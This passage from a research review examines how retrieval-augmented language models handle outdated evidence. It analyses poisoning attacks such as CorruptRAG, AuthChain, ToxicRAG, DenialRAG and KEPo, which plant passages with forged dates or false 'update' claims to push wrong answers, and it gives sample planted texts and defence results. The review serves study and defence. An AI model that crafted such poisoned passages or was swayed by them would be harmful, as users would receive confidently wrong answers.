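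Some prompts also included a line from a record of replacements. The researchers deleted half of the record's entries, so the line wrongly listed 24 of the replaced documents as in force. Without the line, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each caught 23 of the 24 outdated citations. With it, Gemini caught 1 and GPT-5.5 caught 9. When the line was changed to "no replacement recorded", which was true, they still caught only 6 and 10. Both models could usually recognise the replacement from the documents, but they gave more weight to a short statement about the older document's status.

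### Inside the model

Ahmed and colleagues also examined how the question date affects the answer inside Qwen 72B and Llama 70B. A language model represents each piece of text in a prompt as a long list of numbers, which changes from layer to layer. The researchers ran pairs of prompts that differed only in the question date. They copied the numbers for the date from the run in which the passage was valid into the run in which it had expired, and left the rest of the prompt unchanged.

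The models' preference then moved strongly back towards the old answer. In Llama, the swap multiplied the odds of the old answer over the new one by about 2,500, almost exactly as much as changing the date in the prompt did. Copying the numbers for the passage's own date, which was the same in both prompts, had almost no effect.

The researchers swapped those numbers at the start of the model's processing, where the numbers represent little besides the date, so the swap was nearly the same as editing the prompt. This makes the result less surprising. The results from later layers are more informative. The effect of the date gradually reached the position from which the model produces its answer, and about 75% of it was there by layer 39 in Llama.

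Part of this transfer depended on attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. The same heads were active when the models compared two ordinary dates or checked whether a number passed a threshold. In layer 39 of Llama, the selected heads accounted for 39% of the effect in the validity task, 36% in the date comparison and 35% in the number task. The models therefore seem to use a fairly general mechanism for comparing quantities rather than one specific to deciding whether evidence is out of date. This finding comes from only ten test questions per model.

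The analysis also covered only questions on which the model's preference changed with the question date. Each model had 20 such questions, but with dates alone, one model had switched on only 6 of the 50 reversals and the other on 7. The prompts therefore probably stated when each recommendation ended. If so, the analysis shows how the models compare a question date with a known end date, but it cannot explain how they might infer an end date they haven't been given.

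### Why two passages may be easier than one

Dates alone had little effect in the 50-reversal test, but swapping the dates of two competing passages shifted GPT-4-turbo's direct answers by 73 points in Chiang and Lee's experiment. Comparing dates may be easier than inferring that a claim has expired, which could explain the difference. When a second passage gives a different answer, the conflict suggests that something has changed, and the model only has to compare dates. With one passage, the model has to infer without prompting that something has changed, and work out when. This explanation is an interpretation, since the two studies used different models, questions and tasks.

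The closest existing test is a pilot by Shah and colleagues, who asked judges to check the same citation at two question dates, one before the cited document was replaced and one after. The score is the percentage of outdated citations a judge caught minus the percentage of valid ones it wrongly rejected as outdated. A judge that called every citation outdated would score zero.

| What the judge received | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen 2.5 32B |
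|---|---|---|
| The older document alone | 25 | −69 |
| Both documents | 71 | −2 |
| Both documents, with the newer one's notice of replacement | 92 | −2 |
| Both documents and a correct status line | 100 | 77 |

Claude's scores fit the interpretation well. It did much better when it was also given the newer document, and better again when that document included a notice of what it replaced. This notice is real update wording, unlike the "most current" label, and it also improved the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and an open model from OpenAI. Qwen was also less wrong with the newer document, but it still rejected nearly every older citation, whatever the question date.

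In the main experiment, the judges used the question date more successfully. With both documents and no status line, GPT-5.5 caught 46 of 48 outdated citations and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 43. Neither model wrongly rejected any of the same citations when the question was dated earlier, before the newer document existed. The judges could still see the newer document in that case, so a judge that simply preferred the most recent document would have rejected the citations.

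The models could still mistake a newer document for a replacement. The researchers included 48 older standards that a later standard had amended but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly reported 8 of them as replaced and Gemini did so for 6, always where the two titles were nearly identical. Some of these judgements are defensible, because a few of the later standards introduced a new version of the same protocol.

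Research on the memory of personal assistants shows a similar difference. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice that something a user said earlier no longer holds. In some cases the later remark is about the same subject, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In others the model has to infer the consequence, as when someone who cycles to work breaks a leg. Asked directly whether the earlier fact still held, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 92% of the first kind of case and 69% of the second. GPT-5.4 was right in only 35% and 9%, so a later remark about the same subject does not make the task easy for every model.

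Gemini often failed to use the changes it had detected. When a request was based on the old fact, such as a request for a bicycle maintenance plan, its success rate fell to 30% if the later remark was about the same subject and 14% if the model had to infer the change.

Dates cannot be the only reason a second passage helps, though. In *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models to write code that called a function whose required inputs had changed. With only the old version of the function in the prompt, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B wrote an obsolete call in 15 of 17 tasks and GPT-4.1 mini in 13. Adding the current version reduced these counts to 4 and 5, even though the prompt contained no dates and did not label either version as current. The models may have recognised the newer version from training, or it may have suited the surrounding code better.

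In the sports test by Walters and colleagues, putting the current page into the prompt helped some models more than others. gpt-oss-20b went from endorsing 11 of 47 outdated claims to 1 of 50, but Qwen3 8B went only from 16 to 8 of 49. In a related test, the prompt stated a footballer's old club and included a page naming the new one. When Qwen3 8B failed, the new club often ranked higher than the old one partway through the model's layers but lost its lead in the final layers.

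### How to test the explanation

A direct test could use the 50 reversals from Ahmed and colleagues, with the same models and the same two question dates throughout. It would compare four kinds of prompt:

| Evidence in the prompt | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Old passage with its date | Whether the model can infer that the claim has expired |
| Old and new passages without dates | Whether the new answer alone is enough |
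| Old and new passages with dates | Whether comparing dates helps |
| Old passage with a stated end date | Whether the model can apply a known limit |

If comparing dates is the easy part, models should match their answers to the question date far more often with two dated passages than with the old passage alone or two undated passages. If they do just as well with the undated pair, they must have learned during training when the recommendation changed, and this explanation would be wrong or at least incomplete.

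The test needs the earlier question date because the newer passage is published after it, which makes the old answer right at that date. A model that always chose the newest passage would give the new answer at both question dates and have a gap of zero, however strongly it responded to dates. Guidance often comes out before it applies, so each new passage should be published on the day its recommendation took effect.

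The researchers should also ask each model, in a separate question, when each recommendation changed. If a model gives the correct date but still fails when given only the old passage, it has trouble applying that information. If it can't give the date, the failure shows only that the dates of the passage and the question were not enough to work out the answer.

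## Forged dates and false updates in poisoned passages

Most outdated passages come from pages that nobody has revised, but an attacker can also plant a page to make a system give a particular wrong answer. Security researchers call the planted text a poisoned passage, and the attack success rate is the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. *PoisonedRAG* (2024), the attack that later work most often uses for comparison, plants passages that simply state the wrong answer, by default five for each question, and does not try to make them look recent. Several newer attacks plant only one passage and present the wrong answer as new information, so that the correct passages retrieved with it look outdated.

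### Three ways to make a wrong answer look current

Consider again the invented museum where Tomas Lind became director in July 2024. In October 2026, an attacker could make a wrong name look current in any of these ways:

| Form of attack | Example | Publication date |
|---|---|---|
| An old text with a new date | The 2021 profile of Ines Duarte, redated to September 2026 | False |
| A new page with a false claim | A page published today that names Pavel Orsini as director | True |
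| A text that calls the right answer outdated | A page claiming that Lind has left and Orsini has taken over | True, false or missing |

Republishing an old text, as in TREK, can only bring back an answer that used to be right. This is most dangerous to systems that rely on dates. Ahmed and colleagues tested a date-aware reranker on an index with one current and two outdated documents for each question. When the dates were wrong, the reranker never selected the current document in any of the four subjects, so it did worse than an ordinary search that ignored dates.

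An attacker who publishes a false claim on a new page doesn't need to forge the date, because the page is newer than the genuine pages already in the collection. Checking when the page first appeared would only confirm that its date is accurate. The attacker can also choose any answer, including one that was never true.

A poisoned passage can call the right answer outdated. Because this claim is in the text itself, it still works when software strips the metadata. It also gives the model a reason to disregard conflicting passages. An attacker can add a false date, but doesn't have to.

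### What the attacker needs

This kind of attack works only if the attacker can add a page to the collection and the search returns it. The page must also remain credible alongside true passages, and the language model must mistake the contradiction between them for an update. Each of these premises is open to reasonable objection.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that attackers could realistically add a page because many systems draw on sources that the public can edit, such as Wikipedia and Reddit. This doesn't apply to a company or court that admits only documents its staff have checked. The attacker also has to anticipate the question. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a passage planted for "What century do we live in?" did not change the answer to "Are we living in the 19th century?". Simple rewording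 is less of an obstacle. *One Shot Dominance* (2025), which introduced the AuthChain attack, found that rephrasing the questions lowered the attack's success rate by at most 6 percentage points.

Getting the page retrieved was easy in most of these experiments. Zhang and colleagues used questions from three standard collections, Natural Questions (Google searches), HotpotQA (questions that often require combining facts from several texts) and MS MARCO (Bing searches). Their passages reached the top five results for 95–100% of the questions, although the collections held between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts. Each passage contained the target question, so it closely matched what the user would type. The experiments did not include web search engines, which use many other ranking factors and may be harder to manipulate.

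A poisoned passage can also be retrieved and still fail to produce the attacker's answer. Zhang and colleagues compared their attack with an older one that optimises a text only to match the question. The older attack's texts reached the top five results for at least 99% of the questions but produced the attacker's answer for only 1–10%.

True passages may outweigh a single false one. In *PoisonedRAG*, the attack's success rate fell when the search returned more passages than the attacker had planted, because the additional ones were clean. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also found that attacks became much less effective when a larger collection supplied more correct passages. But when Zhang and colleagues checked the top five results for 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, most questions had fewer than three relevant passages.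 And *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) found that a single planted passage was enough to reproduce most of PoisonedRAG's successes.

When true passages are added, false updates still mislead models more often than plain false claims do. Zhang and colleagues added five correct passages to the collection for each question and increased the number of results from five to ten. With one planted passage per question, the success rate of PoisonedRAG, which makes plain false claims, fell from 69–83% to 1–17%. The rate for their own attack, which calls the right answer outdated, fell from 92–98% to 72–81%.

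This difference makes some sense because when a fact has just changed, one new page will contradict many older ones, so a genuine update looks much like a planted one. A model that always followed the majority would resist the attack but would also miss genuine updates.

The remaining premise, that the model treats the contradiction as an update, is the hardest to test because a wrong answer doesn't show why the model gave it. The model may have relied on the claim about time, or it may have followed the passage that answered the question most directly.

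### Three attacks that plant one passage

CorruptRAG, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, uses a planted passage that describes sources with the correct answer as out of date and claims that recent data support a wrong answer. One version uses fixed wording, and in the other a language model rewrites the text to read more naturally.

AuthChain puts the wrong answer in a connected account that covers every element of the question. It then adds a statement in which a suitable institution confirms the wrong answer, with a recent or upcoming date. For example, when the question is who flew the aircraft L'Oiseau Blanc, the correct answer is Charles Nungesser, but the planted passage names Georges Guynemer and claims that an international aviation body will confirm this in 2025.

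In *ToxicRAG* (September 2026), Lu, Li and colleagues go further and invent a history of how the wrong answer came to be accepted. Their passage states what people used to believe, describes made-up discoveries or decisions that overturned it, and lists several institutions that supposedly now agree on the new answer. The language model that wrote the passage then uses it to answer the question. If the model doesn't give the wrong answer, it revises the passage, up to twice by default.

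The table shows the range of success rates across the models in each study. Each attack targeted 100 questions from each collection and planted one passage per question.

| Attack | Models that answered the questions | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorruptRAG, both versions | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | 85–97% | 84–98% | 85–96% |
| AuthChain | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and 70B, DeepSeek V3 | 74–81% | 85–90% | 74–85% |
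| ToxicRAG | Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen3 4B | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

These rates can't be used to rank the attacks, because the models, collections and scoring all differ. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 48–83% of questions when limited to one passage, and a planted instruction to give the wrong answer succeeded on 64–95%.

### How the attacks fared against defences

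Defences against planted instructions did little against CorruptRAG, because its passages contain claims rather than instructions. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to look for instructions in the retrieved passages, and it caught 83–96% of the planted instructions but at most 10% of the CorruptRAG passages. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to ignore instructions in the retrieved text changed CorruptRAG's success rate by no more than 3 points.

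Rewording the question before the search lowered the success rate of the fixed-wording version of the attack from 92% to 74% on MS MARCO, partly because the planted passage appeared in the top five results less often. On the other two collections, the rates fell by 6 points or less.

The AuthChain paper tests two defences that affect how the model weighs evidence. InstructRAG has the model explain how the documents support an answer, and AstuteRAG has it compare the documents with its own knowledge. AuthChain's attack success rate was 74–90% without a defence, 25–60% with InstructRAG and 11–52% with AstuteRAG, depending on the model and collection.

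Three rounds of ordinary dialogue on the subject before the question also reduced AuthChain's success rate on GPT-3.5, from 74–90% to 54–61%. The researchers suggest that the dialogue may have contained support for the correct answer.

### ToxicRAG's small collections

Lu and colleagues tested only models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and they searched small subsets of the original collections. For Natural Questions, they kept 115–127 of about 2.7 million clean passages and added 100 planted ones, so 44–47% of the searchable passages were planted. For HotpotQA, with 200 clean passages, a third were planted.

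This setup changes the attack considerably. On Natural Questions, planted passages made up 47% of the top five results on average, or more than two per question, although only one had been written for each question. The others had been written for different questions and took places that clean passages could have filled. With so few clean passages, the passage planted for that question also faced little competition. Lu and colleagues state that their main results do not measure retrieval from the full collections.

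MS MARCO was a harder test, with 9,139 clean passages, though the full collection has about 8.8 million. A planted passage reached the top five for only 66% of the questions, yet the attack's success rate was 61–63%. If the attack could succeed only when a planted passage was retrieved, it worked more than 90% of the time when one was. Retrieval was probably the main obstacle, which suggests that the models did little to stop the attack.

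In a separate test on HotpotQA, Lu and colleagues increased the number of clean documents from 1,000 to 100,000. ToxicRAG's success rate varied less than CorruptRAG's, but the largest collection tested was only about 2% of the full HotpotQA collection.

ToxicRAG's advantage over other attacks is also uncertain. It beat the strongest alternative by up to 11 points and tied with it in one case, but each figure comes from a single run and the attacks may have faced different questions. The paper also reports different results for what appears to be the same setup. Against Llama 3 8B, success rates were 88% on Natural Questions, 80% on HotpotQA and 62% on MS MARCO in the main results, but 71%, 70% and 56% in the test of different retrievers. Differences of 6 to 17 points between runs could easily hide or create an 11-point advantage. Lu and colleagues leave tests of defences to future work.

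### The cast of a 1995 film cannot change

In one ToxicRAG example, the question is who played Mr Willoughby in the 1995 film of *Sense and Sensibility*. The answer is Greg Wise, but the attacker wants the system to name Hugh Grant, another actor in the film. The planted passage claims that newly found studio contracts revealed an error in the old cast lists, and that several film institutions now credit Grant. A passage about an officeholder could instead claim that someone new has taken over, but that wouldn't work for a role in a film that came out decades ago.

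The cast could not have changed since 1995, so the false update has to be presented as a correction. A later date does little to support a correction, which is presumably why the passage also invents contracts and institutions. A reader that asked whether the cast could have changed would see that the claim depends on whether the contracts exist.

CorruptRAG's examples are cruder. One passage says that it is outdated to call the nucleus the centre of heredity in a cell, and that the latest data point to the mitochondrion. Another says that it is outdated to name Uruguay as host and winner of the first football World Cup, and gives Brazil instead. GPT-4o mini gave the attacker's answer in both cases, even though neither fact could have changed.

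But some late corrections are genuine, so a reader can't reject them all. Some questions in these collections have answers that change, such as who currently represents a congressional district. None of the three studies reports results separately for facts that can change and facts that cannot, so it is unclear whether false updates work better where a real update would be plausible.

### How much of the success comes from the claim about time?

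To answer this, an experimenter would have to remove only the dates and update wording from a planted passage, and none of the three studies does so.

Zhang and colleagues deleted words from CorruptRAG's passages, one at a time. Removing "outdated" lowered the success rate by at most 5 points, and removing "latest" lowered it by at most 6. But without "outdated", the passage still cited the latest data, and without "latest", it still called the older sources outdated. Both versions also still said that the right answer was incorrect. The test shows that the attack doesn't depend on one particular word, but not what would happen without any reference to time.

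AuthChain's poisoned passages include a dated statement attributed to an institution. To test its effect, the researchers used 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without documents. They replaced the right answer in genuine documents with a wrong one, then compared these altered documents with versions that also included the statement. When three-quarters of the documents in the prompt were correct, the statement raised the attack's success rate from 2.5% to 46.1% for GPT-4o, from 16.8% to 42.9% for GPT-4 and from 7.6% to 47.0% for GPT-3.5.

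These effects are large, but they reflect the combination of the institution's name, the date and a repetition of the wrong answer. A statement from the same institution without a date might have worked just as well. The same problem affects AuthChain's main results, where adding the statement to the connected account raised the average success rate by 14 to 25 points, depending on the collection.

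ToxicRAG did not test its story with any part removed. It varied the number of institutions between 5 and 25, which made little difference, but this does not show the effect of claiming that knowledge had changed.

In *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026), the attacker plants a passage that names the right answer, rejects it and explains why earlier sources supposedly got it wrong. In one example, the passage falsely claims that season 4 of the television series *Chicago Fire* has 24 episodes rather than 23, and that older summaries counted a two-part finale as one episode.

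They tested shortened versions of these passages on four models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The table gives the average success rates.

| Version of the passage | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full passage | 79.0% | 76.8% | 70.2% |
| One sentence rejecting the right answer, without the explanation | 75.8% | 73.5% | 62.8% |
| No rejection, only the wrong answer | 58.5% | 64.2% | 52.0% |

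Removing the rejection altogether caused a drop of 12.6 to 20.5 points, while shortening it to one sentence caused a drop of only 3.2 to 7.4 points. For these models, saying that the right answer is wrong seems to matter more than explaining why earlier sources were mistaken. CorruptRAG also rejects the right answer, so part of its success may have little to do with time. But this evidence is indirect, because Zhurekbay and colleagues did not test the effect of removing only the references to time.

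The other attack targets GraphRAG, a kind of system that extracts facts from documents, links them in a network and searches the network. *KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) plants a dated history that starts from a true fact and ends with a false one. The final event has the date of the attack, which makes it the latest in the series. When GraphRAG searched the network for individual facts, this attack succeeded on 72.2% of questions on average, compared with 54.1% for CorruptRAG and 40.1% for PoisonedRAG.

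On an ordinary RAG system, the dated history had no advantage. It succeeded on 79.8% of questions, compared with 79.9% for CorruptRAG and 79.8% for PoisonedRAG. Chen and colleagues argue that the history connects the false fact to genuine ones in the network, which helps the search find it. The history's advantage in GraphRAG may therefore come as much from retrieval as from persuasion. Removing whole steps of the history lowered the success rate, but those steps contain events and names as well as dates.

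The tie on ordinary RAG is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' results, where CorruptRAG clearly beat PoisonedRAG. The number of planted passages may explain the difference. If PoisonedRAG used its default of five here, repetition could have made up for the lack of a claim about time in its passages.

A cleaner test would plant several versions of one short passage in otherwise identical prompts. One version would state only the wrong answer, a second would add that the right answer is mistaken, and a third would instead add that the right answer is out of date. Each would appear with and without a recent publication date. If the "out of date" version misled models no more often than the "mistaken" version, the attack would work because it contradicts the right answer, not because it claims an update. The test should include both changeable and fixed facts, since claiming that a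 fact has changed should help the attack only when the fact can change.

### False updates and newer models

Zhurekbay and colleagues also repeated the older attacks on newer models. The next table shows their results averaged over the three question collections, with one planted passage per question and no defence. For CorruptRAG, it uses the version rewritten by a language model.

| Model | PoisonedRAG | AuthChain | CorruptRAG | DenialRAG |
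|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 85% | 77% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 79% | 72% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51% | 73% | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 52% | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47% | 60% | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 63% | 84% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 38% | 79% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43% | 44% | 52% | 52% |

The GPT-5.5 results are the best hint so far that a claim about time can matter. CorruptRAG and DenialRAG both name the right answer and reject it, but CorruptRAG mainly calls it outdated, while DenialRAG mainly calls it a misconception. CorruptRAG succeeded about twice as often on GPT-5.5. The comparison is only suggestive, because the passages differ in other ways, including length, and DenialRAG's example also mentions earlier sources and updated records. CorruptRAG had no such advantage on the older and smaller models.

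The scoring may exaggerate some of these rates. Zhurekbay and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the response, so a model that mentioned the planted claim to reject it would count as fooled. They used the same rule for every attack, but some passages may provoke more of these rejections than others.

Success rates also vary widely between studies. Against GPT-4o, the rewritten version of CorruptRAG succeeded on 85–89% of questions in Zhang and colleagues' study but on only 36–57% here. AuthChain's success rate dropped from 81–88% to 38–67%. Both studies of each attack used the same retriever and the top five results, so differences in the questions, the wording of the passages or the prompt probably explain the gap. A single success rate is therefore a poor guide to how well an attack would work on another system.

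Some defences greatly reduced CorruptRAG's success rate in this study. RobustRAG limits the influence of any single passage by having the model answer from separate groups of passages and then combining the answers by a vote. With this defence, the attack succeeded 6–40% of the time across six models. AstuteRAG reduced the success rate from 80–91% to 4–8% on GPT-5.2, but only from 66–83% to 52–77% on GPT-5 mini. These tests did not include GPT-5.5.

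These figures may, however, overstate how well the defences work. The researchers kept only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack, and many of these have answers that do not change over time. For such questions, trusting the model's own knowledge or the majority of passages usually leads to the right answer. But if a minister resigned yesterday, either approach could make the system reject the only correct page. A fair test would mix planted updates with genuine ones and measure how many of each the system accepts.

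### From research systems to real ones

*ConfusedPilot* (2024) tested planted documents on Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. One document described its information as the most recent. The paper also found that Copilot's answers could still include information from deleted documents, so removing a planted document may not end its influence immediately.

This test used a commercial product, but the researchers planted the documents themselves. Lu and colleagues used research systems built from public question collections and submitted nothing to a public search engine. These experiments show what a planted page can do once a system retrieves it, but not how often people forge dates or updates to influence AI answers.

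Measuring that would be difficult even with real search logs. A shop that puts a new date on an old product guide to attract readers leaves much the same traces as an attacker who republishes an old text to mislead a model. If a page makes a false claim but has a true date, the date would not help detect it.

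## Checking dates and limiting the weight they carry

A retrieval system can check whether a page's date is accurate and limit how much dates count when it ranks passages. Checking can expose an old text with a new date, but a false page written today would pass because its date is accurate, so even accurate dates should have limited influence.

### Where a page's date comes from

Software can look for a page's date in at least six places:

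| Source | Who controls it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Visible byline, such as "Updated 14 February" | The site's owner | The date the owner wants readers to see |
| Structured data, which are machine-readable fields in the page's code | The site's owner or publishing software | The stated dates of publication and last change |
| Sitemap, a file that lists a site's pages for search engines | The site's owner or publishing software | When the page last changed, according to the site |
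| Server header, a line that the web server sends with the page | The site's owner or hosting company | When the file last changed, or only when the server assembled the page |
| First crawl | Whoever runs the crawler | That the page existed by that day |
| Web archive | The archive | That a particular text was at that address on that day |

Whoever runs a site can usually change the first four. They could put the same false date in the byline, structured data and sitemap, so agreement among the three is poor evidence that the date is true. A mismatch can still reveal an accident, such as a byline that nobody updated.

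The date of a first crawl or an archived copy is stronger evidence than the page's own date, because it comes from someone other than the site's owner. However, it gives only a minimum age for the text. A text archived in 2021 cannot have first appeared in 2026, but a text whose earliest copy is from 2026 may be much older, because crawlers can take a long time to find a page and archives miss many pages.

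### How search engines choose a date

Google describes the "byline date" beside a search result as an estimate of when the page was published or updated, so the date could refer to either event. Google (2019) says it combines several sources because each can have problems. For example, a page may lack a clear visible date, or its structured data may use the wrong time zone.

The software can also pick the wrong date from a page. Google advises publishers who notice this to remove or play down other dates, such as those next to links to related stories. It also advises them not to use the date of an event as the page's publication date. If a page published in March announces a conference in November, using the November date would make the page look eight months newer than it is. Search Engine Journal's *Google Recommends Multiple Date Signals On Webpages* reports that Google's Danny Sullivan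 reminded publishers to supply several date signals after a date mistake in Google News.

In its 2019 guidance, Google also tells publishers not to "artificially freshen a story" without adding significant information or having another compelling reason. Nor should they publish a very slightly changed version of a story, delete the original and redirect its address to the new one. These rules describe republication quite precisely, but dishonest publishers can ignore them.

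According to Google's *Sitemaps ping endpoint is going away* (2023), if a site reports that a page changed yesterday when it last changed seven years ago, Google will eventually stop believing the site's modification dates. In a Search Engine Roundtable report, Google's Gary Illyes said that Google's trust in a site's sitemap dates is binary, at least when he last checked. Google can also stop showing a site's dates in search results if the site fakes them, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Date Bylines In Search Results Snippets Penalty* (2017).

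These penalties depend on a site's record, so they should work best against sites that repeatedly give false dates. A site with years of accurate dates could still publish a false one. The penalties also apply to Google's use of dates, so a language model that reads the page directly will still see the false byline date unless its search tool supplies a corrected one.

### How often sites report the wrong date

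Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On lastmod Tag In XML Sitemap* reproduces figures Bing published on sitemap errors. Bing found that 58% of hosts had at least one sitemap and that 84% of these sitemaps included modification dates. The dates were correct in 79% of cases, set incorrectly in 18%, and given for only some pages in the remaining 3%. If these last three figures refer to sitemaps with modification dates, fewer than 40% of hosts supply correct dates this way (0.58 × 0.84 × 0.79 = 0.38).

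Many of the errors seem accidental. Search Engine Land's *Microsoft Bing to rely more on lastmod date in XML sitemap files* reports that the biggest problem was sitemaps with the same date for every page, because the software had recorded when it generated the sitemap instead of when each page changed. Google's *Best practices for XML sitemaps and RSS/Atom feeds* (2014) had warned against updating the date every time a server sends the file. A retrieval system could catch many of these errors by ignoring a sitemap that gives every page the same date.

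Wrong sitemap dates can cause problems before a language model reads anything. Bing's *The Importance of Setting the "lastmod" Tag in Your Sitemap* explains that search engines use these dates to decide how often to visit a site and which pages to index. If a sitemap doesn't report a real change, the search engine may keep the old version longer. Bing's *Keeping Content Discoverable with Sitemaps in AI Powered Search* asks for accurate dates and recommends reporting changes immediately, which it considers especially important for freshness in AI search.

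Bing's figures cover only the dates that sites declare in sitemaps. It is hard to find comparable figures on how often software extracts the wrong date from a page's text.

### A worked example

Suppose a reranker scores each passage with this formula:

score = 0.7 × relevance + 0.3 × 0.5^(age in years)

Relevance runs from 0 to 1, and the second part starts at 1 and halves with every year of age. A true, three-year-old passage with a relevance of 0.85 scores 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.125 = 0.63. The table compares it with a false passage that is slightly less relevant.

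| Passage | Relevance | Age used in the formula | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True passage | 0.85 | 3 years | 0.63 |
| False passage with its real date | 0.75 | 5 years | 0.53 |
| The same false passage, redated to today | 0.75 | 0 years | 0.83 |
| The redated passage, scored by when a crawler first saw its text | 0.75 | 5 years | 0.53 |
| A newly written false passage | 0.75 | 0 years | 0.83 |

The new date moves the false passage from below the true one to well above it. No three-year-old passage could outrank it, because even perfect relevance would give such a passage a score of only 0.74. Using the date when a crawler first saw the text corrects the forged date, but the newly written page keeps its score of 0.83 because its date is true.

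Reducing the date's weight would help. If the weights for relevance and date still add up to 1, the true passage outranks the new false one once the date's weight falls below about 0.10. But suppose the three-year-old passage is outdated and the new one is a genuine update. The formula's inputs would be the same, so any weight low enough to rank the false passage second would also rank the update second.

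The formula also needs a rule for future dates. A page dated one year from now has an age of −1, which makes the date part 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and raises the false passage's score to 1.125, above the maximum of 1 for passages with past or present dates. A system can prevent this by rejecting future dates or giving them no more weight than today's date.

### What a first-seen date can miss

To detect republication, a system has to compare texts as well as web addresses. If someone copies a 2021 article to a new site in 2026, a crawler will first record the new address that year, and only a comparison with older texts will reveal the article's real age. An attacker could try to avoid a match by having a language model reword the article, so that the old claim appears in text that has never been crawled before.

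Matching whole pages can also make new information look old. If a company changes "30 days" to "60 days" in a long policy document, nearly all the text stays the same, so a system that matches the document to its earlier version could assign the old date to the new rule. Recording when each sentence first appeared would avoid this, but it requires more storage and access to every version of the page.

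Sometimes a new date on an unchanged text is accurate and useful. A doctor may review a page of medical advice, find it still correct and add the date of the review. Replacing this date with the date the text first appeared would discard evidence that the advice still holds. A system could keep both dates, but it would need evidence that the review took place.

### Reranking with accurate and missing dates

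The date-aware reranker that Ahmed and colleagues tested gives dates as much weight as relevance:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × r + 0.1 × u

Similarity measures how closely the document's meaning matches the question's. The value r is the document's year, rescaled so that the oldest document in the index has 0 and the newest has 1. The value u is 1 if the text contains explicit wording that one thing supersedes another, and 0 otherwise. The reranker applies this formula to the four documents that best match the question.

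The table shows the share of answers the researchers counted as poisoned by outdated evidence, first with ordinary search and then with the reranker. The percentages are consistent with counts out of all 100 legal and 87 medical questions, so they seem to include questions the models could not answer without documents.

| Subject and model | Correct dates: ordinary search | Correct dates: reranker | No dates: ordinary search | No dates: reranker |
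|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.0% | 54.0% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 61.0% | 75.0% | 71.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.9% | 56.3% | 59.8% | 57.5% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% | 52.9% | 49.4% | 50.6% |

With correct dates, the reranker reduced the harm by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, and three of the four reductions were statistically significant. Without dates, the changes were small and none was significant. Even in the best case, more than half of the answers were still poisoned. The test was hard because the index contained two outdated documents for every current one.

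In an earlier, more idealised test, a simple rule favouring recent documents reduced the number of poisoned answers from 16 of 66 to zero for GPT-4o and from 27 of 77 to zero for a Claude model. The current document always had a correct date. Ahmed and colleagues warn that this result does not realistically estimate how well the defence works.

They also checked how often the reranker selected the current document when dates were missing, noisy or wrong. It beat ordinary search in 8 of 12 comparisons. It did worse in all four subjects when the dates were wrong, so the eight successes must have come from missing or noisy dates. When dates were missing, the improvement probably came from the bonus for wording about supersession. That bonus can evidently help when no passages have been planted, but a planted passage could earn it too by calling the right answer superseded.

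Another problem is that the formula scales each date between the oldest and newest in the index, so one very old document can almost remove the effect of dates on all the recent ones. Suppose two documents are from 2020 and 2025, and the index runs from 2015 to 2025. Their r values are 0.5 and 1, which gives the newer one an advantage of 0.25 in the final score. If someone adds a document from 1925, the values become 0.95 and 1, and the advantage shrinks to 0.025. A misread date such as 2099 would also shrink the differences between genuine dates.

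### Reranking and filtering with false pages

Hu and colleagues tested three defences in TREK, where some of the misleading pages are republished or fabricated. Their reranker multiplies a relevance score by a weight for the document's age, measured in days before the end of the year that the question asks about:

weight = 2^(−(days/365)²)

The weight is 0.5 after one year, 0.06 after two and 0.002 after three. The model receives the ten documents with the highest scores, so older documents have almost no chance of being included.

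This formula favours republished pages because their false dates are normally later than the dates of the correct evidence. For example, a correct page from 1 March has a weight of 0.62, while a page redated to 1 November has a weight of 0.98. The redated page gets a higher score if it is at least 63% as relevant as the correct one. Many republished pages should easily be that relevant, since they are earlier answers to the same question.

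The second defence, filtering, instructs the model to remove any irrelevant, superseded or untrustworthy documents, then answer in a separate step. The third, structured evidence, has the model extract a possible answer and the supporting text from each document before comparing them. The table gives the share of correct answers when the prompt contains both republished and fabricated pages.

| Method | GPT-5.4-mini, sources visible | GPT-5.4-mini, sources hidden | Qwen3.8 27B, sources visible | Qwen3.8 27B, sources hidden |
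|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 43.1% | 34.0% | 43.1% | 34.7% |
| Reranking by date and relevance | 40.3% | 33.3% | 36.8% | 37.5% |
| Filtering | 57.6% | 43.1% | 59.0% | 43.1% |
| Structured evidence | 35.4% | 34.7% | 42.4% | 35.4% |

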